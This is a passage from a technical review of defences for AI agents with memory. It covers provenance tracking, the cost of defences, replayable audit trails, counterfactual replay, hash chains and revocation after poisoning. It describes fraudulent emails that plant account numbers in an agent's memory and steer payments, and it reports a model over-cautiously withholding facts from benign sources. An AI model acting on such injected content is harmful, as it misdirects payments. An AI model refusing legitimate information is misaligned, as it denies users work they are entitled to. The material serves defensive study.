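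The full transcript of messages also produced no failures, so the graph structure itself may not matter. Spencer suggests that failures depend on whether the record still shows who said what. Fourteen questions are too few to establish a difference between the designs, and a design with no failures could still have a true failure rate as high as about 19%. The emails came from templates and didn't adapt to the defence. Spencer has released a memory library based on the study.

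Attaching a warning to a claim is much less effective than naming who made it. In a separate test with six hostile emails of increasing subtlety, a plain-text memory presented the three believable claims, about a subscription, an invoice and a known contact, as fact, while the graph presented none as fact. Marking a claim "unconfirmed" didn't stop the agent from asserting it later. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports a similar problem in memory products that turn hedged remarks into settled facts. Agents then acted on the confident wording regardless of the source, and notes about uncertainty didn't prevent the harmful decisions.

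*ClawMMU* (2026) builds the distinction into the software. Untrusted content enters its memory as "Evidence" and keeps that status through storage and reloading unless the owner changes it. A check before each action rejects any value that came from untrusted content.

An agent that remembers who made a claim can still be too cautious to use it. While preparing the benchmark, Spencer gave a model the complete record and asked it 220 questions. The model declined to state five facts because the only evidence was a message from someone else, such as a relative's email. Spencer removed those questions, so the accuracy figures don't reflect these refusals. The model could perhaps have stated each fact and said who reported it, which would be enough to inform a reader but not to authorise a payment.

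### What defences cost without an attack

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so a defence's ordinary errors may matter more than its rare successes. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four simple defences on conversations with no attacks in them. One searches messages for injection phrases, one checks their provenance, and one asks a model whether each message looks suspicious. The last, a reranker, asks a model whether to trust each retrieved memory. The agent answered 255 questions in each of three runs, and accuracy below is the change on the 200 ordinary ones:

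| Defence | Blocked or withheld | Change in accuracy, points | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | 0 of 2,250 messages | +0.7 | 0% |
| Provenance check | 0 of 2,250 messages | +0.8 | 0% |
| Suspicion check | 9 of 2,250 messages | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 | 3.0% |
| All four | 9 messages, 101 memories | +4.7 | 4.5% |

No defence detectably reduced accuracy, although the margins of error, 2.4 to 4.6 points, could hide a small reduction. Bhowmik doesn't count the 4.7-point gain as a benefit, because blocking a message changes what the agent stores afterwards, and differences between stored memories alone changed accuracy on one conversation by about 9 points.

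The reranker removed at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, which accuracy alone doesn't show. An outside annotator reviewed 50 of the removals, and Bhowmik settled four unclear cases. Only two of the 50 had any justification in the content. Of the other 48, 26 removed a memory relevant to the question, and in three of those cases a right answer became a wrong one. The reranker saw each memory without the question or the original message, so a version with more context might do better.

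An earlier version of the study attributed a 4.4-point drop in accuracy to the reranker. Changing the model that answered the questions, without any defence, accounted for 2.9 of those points.

These results don't measure the downsides of provenance rules. The conversations don't record where each message came from, so the check treated every message as the user's own and could never block anything. Karunanidhi's Corpus N shows what can happen when such a rule does apply and the useful text comes from a source it doesn't trust.

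### When distrust keeps information from the agent

If a rule hides content that arrives through a distrusted channel, instead of restricting how the agent uses it, the result is a denial of service whenever the agent needs information it can't get any other way. Karunanidhi points out that anyone who can route genuine content through such a channel can make that content impossible to retrieve. This can also happen without an attacker, for example if a developer labels everything from a new supplier portal as untrusted as a precaution.

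The failure is at least easier to notice than a wrong answer. In Corpus N, 96.2% of the reader's answers under the stronger setting amounted to "I don't know." An employee who gets that answer can look elsewhere, but one who gets a wrong account number has no reason to. When nobody will check a value again, giving no answer is usually better than giving a wrong one.

If a gate already accepts account numbers only from the register, hiding the supplier's email from the agent would add little protection to payments. Hiding it would also mean that nobody heard about a genuine change of bank until a payment to the old account failed.

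## Replayable audit trails

A finance assistant that handles enough payments will eventually send one to the wrong account. The company then has to find out which content led to the payment, what else that content reached, and whether its fix works. Good logs make this possible, although they can't control in advance which sources may influence an action.

### Logs, provenance graphs and replays

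A *log* lists events in order. For the supplier payment, it would show that the assistant read the email, saved a note and later paid an invoice. A *provenance graph* links each item to the items it came from, so it connects the payment to the note and the note to the email. A *replay* runs the assistant's software again on recorded inputs to reproduce the original run. A *counterfactual replay* changes one of those inputs, such as the email, and has the model generate new responses from that point.

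| | Question it answers | What the company must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Log | What did the assistant do? | Each tool call with its arguments, each gate verdict, and the version of the policy behind the verdict |
| Provenance graph | Which content went into the note and the payment? | An identifier and provenance tag for each piece of content, each version of a memory, and the links between them |
| Replay | Does the recorded run come out again? | The exact context of each model call, the model's responses, the tools' responses, and the memory as it stood |
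| Counterfactual replay | Would the payment have changed without the email? | All the material for a replay, the exact model and settings, and simulated tools that can answer new requests |

A replay needs the version of the notes that the assistant loaded on the day of the payment, because the assistant may have edited them since. It also needs the policy in force at the time, because an investigator who re-runs the gate under today's policy won't learn why it allowed a payment in March. If the replay leaves out the email, the assistant may look up something it didn't look up originally, so simulated tools need a rule for requests that have no recorded response.

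Logs can also record settings incorrectly. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes DFAH, a harness for re-running financial agents and comparing the results, and recommends keeping the settings that the software actually sent to the provider. In the study itself, the logs gave a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the requests had left the temperature out. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a score for whether the captured evidence is enough to reconstruct a decision, which would let a company find such gaps before it needs the record.

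### Why temperature zero isn't enough

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how often the software picks a less likely one. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

Hosted models don't reliably give the same output for the same input. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives two causes that work together. Computers round numbers after each step of a calculation, so the order of steps can change the result. In ordinary double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes to 1. Providers also process many customers' requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it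 writes afterwards may be different. Some current models also don't accept a temperature setting.

An agent can reach different decisions when the same case is rerun. In Khatchadourian's compliance tests, which used simulated tools, Gemini Flash ran three times on each case at a requested temperature of zero and recorded the same decision all three times on only 68% of cases. Shah observed that a model running locally, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, replays exactly. But in Khatchadourian's tests, a local Qwen model, also at temperature zero with a fixed seed, repeated its decision across eight runs on every compliance case but only 94% of the data-handling cases. A company should therefore measure how consistently even a local model repeats its decisions.

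### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's system, Causal Agent Replay (CAR), reports how often the model chooses the recorded action again, and doesn't assume that it will. (The paper gives no such match rate for a hosted model.) CAR then estimates effects over many runs:

1. It restores the exact context before a chosen step.
2. It changes something there. It can make the model choose again, force a particular action, replace a tool's response, edit the earlier context, or switch to another model.
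3. It lets the agent continue to the end, and repeats this many times.
4. It scores each run and compares how often the bad outcome occurs with and without the change, giving a confidence interval for the difference.

CAR can also look for the step that caused a failure by making the model choose again at each step in turn. But if the model chooses again when it reads the mail, it also makes fresh choices at every later step, so an early, irrelevant step can seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still has a clear effect. After that step, the agent is committed to the outcome. For the supplier payment, this might be when the assistant saved the account number as a fact, three weeks before it paid.

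CAR found the right step in an artificial three-step run where Shah had planted the cause, but it hasn't been shown to do this on real incidents with known causes. The obvious alternative is to have a model read the log and identify the step that caused the problem. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best such method was right about 14% of the time.

### An invented replay of the supplier payment

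In the earlier case, a supplier has two accounts in the register, an email asks the company to use the second, and the assistant pays into that account. Counterfactual replay is useful here because text matching can't detect the email's influence.

The company replays both sessions 50 times with the email and 50 times without it, using a simulated payment tool so that no money moves. It has to include the first session because the note from that session could otherwise carry the email's influence into the payment even with the email removed.

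| | Runs | Paid the second account | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the email | 50 | 38 | p₁ = 0.76 |
| Without the email | 50 | 6 | p₀ = 0.12 |

The estimated effect is 0.76 − 0.12 = 0.64, so the email raised the rate by 64 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/50 + p₀(1 − p₀)/50] = √[0.003648 + 0.002112] ≈ 0.076

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, giving 0.64 ± 0.15, so the true effect probably lies between 49 and 79 percentage points. With only ten runs of each kind and the same rates, the margin would be about 33 points. The formula is also unreliable when a rate is 0 or 1. If none of the 50 runs without the email had paid the second account, the formula would give that rate a standard error of zero, although a true rate of up to about 7% would be compatible with the result. CAR avoids this problem by using a Wilson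 interval for each rate.

These rates cover many runs, but the company wants to know about one payment, and the assistant would sometimes have chosen the second account without the email. If the email never causes the assistant to avoid the second account, then about 84% (0.64/0.76) of the second-account payments made with the email wouldn't have happened without it. That is good evidence that the email mattered, but there is a real chance that the assistant would have made this payment anyway.

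Deleting the email also shortens the context and removes the supplier's name from the inbox, either of which might change the model's behaviour. A better comparison would replace it with an email of similar length from the same sender that doesn't mention accounts. A test in *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) had this problem. A model acting as a gate had to judge a proposed referral after the offer had expired. It approved 18 of 20 requests when the prompt included the agent's reasons and 1 of 20 when it didn't, but removing the reasons also shortened the prompt, so the test can't separate the effects of the two changes.

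### When either of two sources is enough

Suppose the fraudster also left the same request on the supplier portal, and the assistant pays the second account if it sees either message:

| Messages in the context | Pays the second account |
|---|---|
| Email and portal message | Yes |
| Portal message only | Yes |
| Email only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

The agent still makes the payment if only the email or only the portal message is removed, because either one is enough to trigger it. Removing both stops the payment, but an investigator who tested each alone would wrongly conclude that neither caused it.

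CAR has a way to share out the responsibility, the *Shapley value*. It takes every order in which the causes could arrive, measures how much each one changes the outcome when it arrives, and averages the results. Shah applies it to the steps of a run, but it works for sources too. If the email arrives first, it changes the outcome from 0 to 1. If it arrives second, it changes nothing. Its share is

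½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½

and the portal message gets the other half. The same method corrects the opposite mistake. If the assistant needed both messages before it would pay, removing either one would stop the payment, and each would seem fully responsible. Shah tested this second kind of case with two planted causes and an irrelevant third step. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about zero, and they added up to 0.909, compared with a true total of 0.91.

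The number of tests grows quickly, because n sources have 2ⁿ combinations. The audit by Liao and colleagues could score all 256 combinations of eight pieces of context, but 20 emails would have more than a million. CAR tests a random sample of orders instead. An investigator can often run fewer tests by using the provenance graph to group the content, for instance by removing everything from senders the mail system didn't authenticate. If that changes the payment, the investigator can then test smaller groups.

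### Chronicle, NovaFabric and DFAH

Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, each describe a recording system of the same name. Together with DFAH, they cover three rather different jobs:

| | Purpose | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Chronicle | Test changed code against a recorded incident | Right verdict on all 6 incidents, with simulated models |
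| NovaFabric | Produce a record that others can check for tampering and replay | Detected all 3 kinds of tampering tested, but only 2 of 10 workloads with tools finished a replay |
| DFAH | Measure which parts of an agent's behaviour repeat | Two 2026 models agreed on 94–95% of decisions and 45–52% of full paths |

Chronicle records each point where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. A developer can then run some of those points live with new code and replay the rest from the record. For example, if the company has added an account check to its payment tool, Chronicle can run the new tool on the model's original request to pay the fraudster. The test passes if the tool rejects the request. One of the six incidents was very similar. It involved an injected payout account, and the fix was to check the account.

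Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools to find out which ones the tests would catch. The tests caught 51, and none of the other 141 let the unsafe action through. Most of those 141 either affected code that the recorded incident never reached or left the tool's decision on that incident the same. A test that took every response from the record caught none of the changes because it never ran the changed tool. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together, so the results show that the mechanism works but are weak evidence of how many faults it would find elsewhere.

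In NovaFabric's September evaluation, every replay used recorded model responses, but the tools still ran live, so eight of the ten workloads didn't finish. A second report, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's *NovaFabric* of October 2026, describes a version that also supplies recorded responses for some kinds of tools, but it includes no new experiments. Some claims about the system are also narrower now. Its "exact" mode used to run the agent again, but now only reports whether an exact re-run would be possible.

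NovaFabric has an experimental mode for counterfactual replay, but the October version couldn't run the experiment with the supplier's email. In that version, a changed model response reaches the re-run agent, but a changed tool response appears only in the output record. The email arrives as a tool response, so removing it would not affect the assistant.

DFAH's results show that an agent can reach the same decision in repeated runs even when it retrieves different evidence. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in three runs and reached the same decision each time. But in the first run it searched for earlier fixes with a slightly different phrase and found none, while in the other two it found a record of 50 similar cases. Comparing only the decisions or tool names would not reveal this difference. A change of path isn't necessarily an error, and Khatchadourian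 didn't have experts judge which paths were acceptable.

The number of runs also affects the score. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%. Eight runs will all agree only about 43% of the time, although the agent is no less consistent.

### Hash chains

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of some data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the hash function, then

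hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If someone changes the account number in the third entry of a log, the third hash no longer matches. Correcting that hash changes the fourth, then the fifth, and so on to the end, so anyone who holds a copy of the original last hash can detect the change.

The copy has to be somewhere the attacker can't reach. Otherwise, the attacker can edit the entry, recalculate every later hash and leave a chain that looks valid. Deleting the last few entries also leaves a valid chain, and the deletion can go unnoticed unless someone holds a hash from one of the deleted entries. NovaFabric can sign each record, have an outside service timestamp it and enter it in an append-only log, but all of this is optional. According to NovaFabric's project page from November 2026, an auditor can verify an exported record with standard tools. The September paper made a similar claim but added that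 no independent verifier had tried it yet.

A hash chain protects only what goes into it. Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs. Every repeat of a case lost the same calls, so the repeats still agreed perfectly with one another, and all the records passed a format check. A hash chain built from the damaged records would also have verified correctly. A check for required tools caught half of the damaged records, and comparing them with a second list, which the software made as each tool finished, caught every one. The records and the list came from the same process, so an event missing from both would still go unnoticed.

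Gaps like these occur in practice. NovaFabric's evaluation found that three of its streams of evidence had been silently missing because part of the software never received the recorder. After Seyedkazemi Ardebili fixed this, the records still covered only about 65% of the kinds of evidence each scenario called for. NovaFabric also drops events when it can't keep up, to avoid slowing the agent, and records that it dropped them.

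A record can be complete and still be wrong. If the mailbox tool labels the fraudster's email as authenticated, the chain will preserve that label. Anyone with the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. An "allowed" verdict also means little unless the record shows which policy the gate applied. If NovaFabric can't find the program that evaluates its policies, it prints a warning and allows almost every request.

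### Finding and revoking what came from a bad source

Once the company knows that an email was fraudulent, it has to deal with everything that came from it. It can start at the email in the provenance graph and follow the links forwards:

1. *Suspend.* It marks every item it reaches as suspended, including notes, summaries, draft register entries and pending payments. The gate then refuses any action that depends on one of them.
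2. *Sort.* Employees separate the items that came only from the email from those that also used good sources.
3. *Revoke or rebuild.* They revoke the first group. They rebuild the second from the remaining sources, for example by having the assistant write a supplier summary again without the email.
4. *Recover.* They ask the bank to return any payment already made, and correct anything the assistant told other people.

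Suspending first matters because the assistant may otherwise make another payment from the same note during sorting. Employees should also keep the revoked items where the assistant can't load them, since investigators may need them.

NovaFabric completed 99% of its searches within 45.5 milliseconds when following links five steps deep through a graph of 10 million links. It also records separately which run wrote a memory and which runs read it. If a memory turns out to be poisoned, investigators can trace its source through the run that wrote it and check whether the runs that read it caused further damage.

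The usefulness of the result depends on the links. If the system follows the join rule, the graph connects the email to everything the assistant wrote after reading it, and the company may have to suspend weeks of good work. Counterfactual replay can show which of those items the email changed, but it takes many runs for each item. Missing links are worse, because the graph may then leave out records that the email did affect. For example, if an employee read the fraudster's number in the assistant's answer and typed it into the register, the graph may not connect the register to the email. Searching every register and note for the account number is easy and would catch that case.

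### Storage, privacy and deletion

Keeping the exact context of every model call takes a lot of space if the company stores each one in full, because each prompt usually repeats the previous one. Suppose a run has n calls and each adds m tokens. The stored total is

m · n(n + 1)/2

If an audit trail stores the full prompt for every call, 40 calls that add 2,000 tokens each take up 1.64 million tokens, although the final prompt has only 80,000. Storing the shared text once and recording only what each call added avoids most of this duplication. In Chronicle's small simulated agents, each recorded point took at most 1.44 kilobytes.

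Privacy is a harder problem because a record complete enough to replay contains everything the assistant read, including other people's mail. According to the October report, NovaFabric's "minimal" setting still stores the full prompts and responses. NovaFabric's scanner removed all 14 kinds of planted credentials in a test, but it looks for known patterns, so it can miss passwords and most personal data. Removing more would protect people better but make replays less faithful, since the model would no longer receive the original text.

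Storing hashes instead of the text doesn't always keep the text private. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so anyone with a copy of its hash could try them all quickly. A hash that also depends on a key prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people ask for their personal data to be erased in many circumstances, which conflicts with a log that nobody can alter. One solution is to encrypt each person's data under a separate key and put the encrypted version in the chain. Destroying the key makes the data unreadable, but every hash still matches. NovaFabric offers this, but only for runs recorded with the option switched on and only for the personal data it detects. The GDPR also exempts data needed for legal claims from erasure. NovaFabric keeps the keys while a legal hold is in force, but in the October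 version, a single hold blocks every erasure in the system, including those for people unconnected to the dispute.

The company can keep some records longer than others. The provenance graph, the tags and the gate verdicts take up little space, and they are enough for finding and revoking what came from a bad source. The full contexts are mainly useful for replays, and a counterfactual replay becomes impossible once the provider withdraws the model. After that, the company has much less reason to keep the years of employees' and suppliers' mail they contain.

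### The EU AI Act's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that provide and use such systems must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

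These duties were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Paying suppliers isn't a listed use, so Article 12 probably won't apply to the finance assistant.

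For the systems it covers, Article 12 doesn't specify what each log entry must contain, except in remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of each use and the input that led to a match. As Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out, the Act doesn't prescribe a tamper-evident format either. A company could probably comply with a log that has no provenance tags and can't be replayed.
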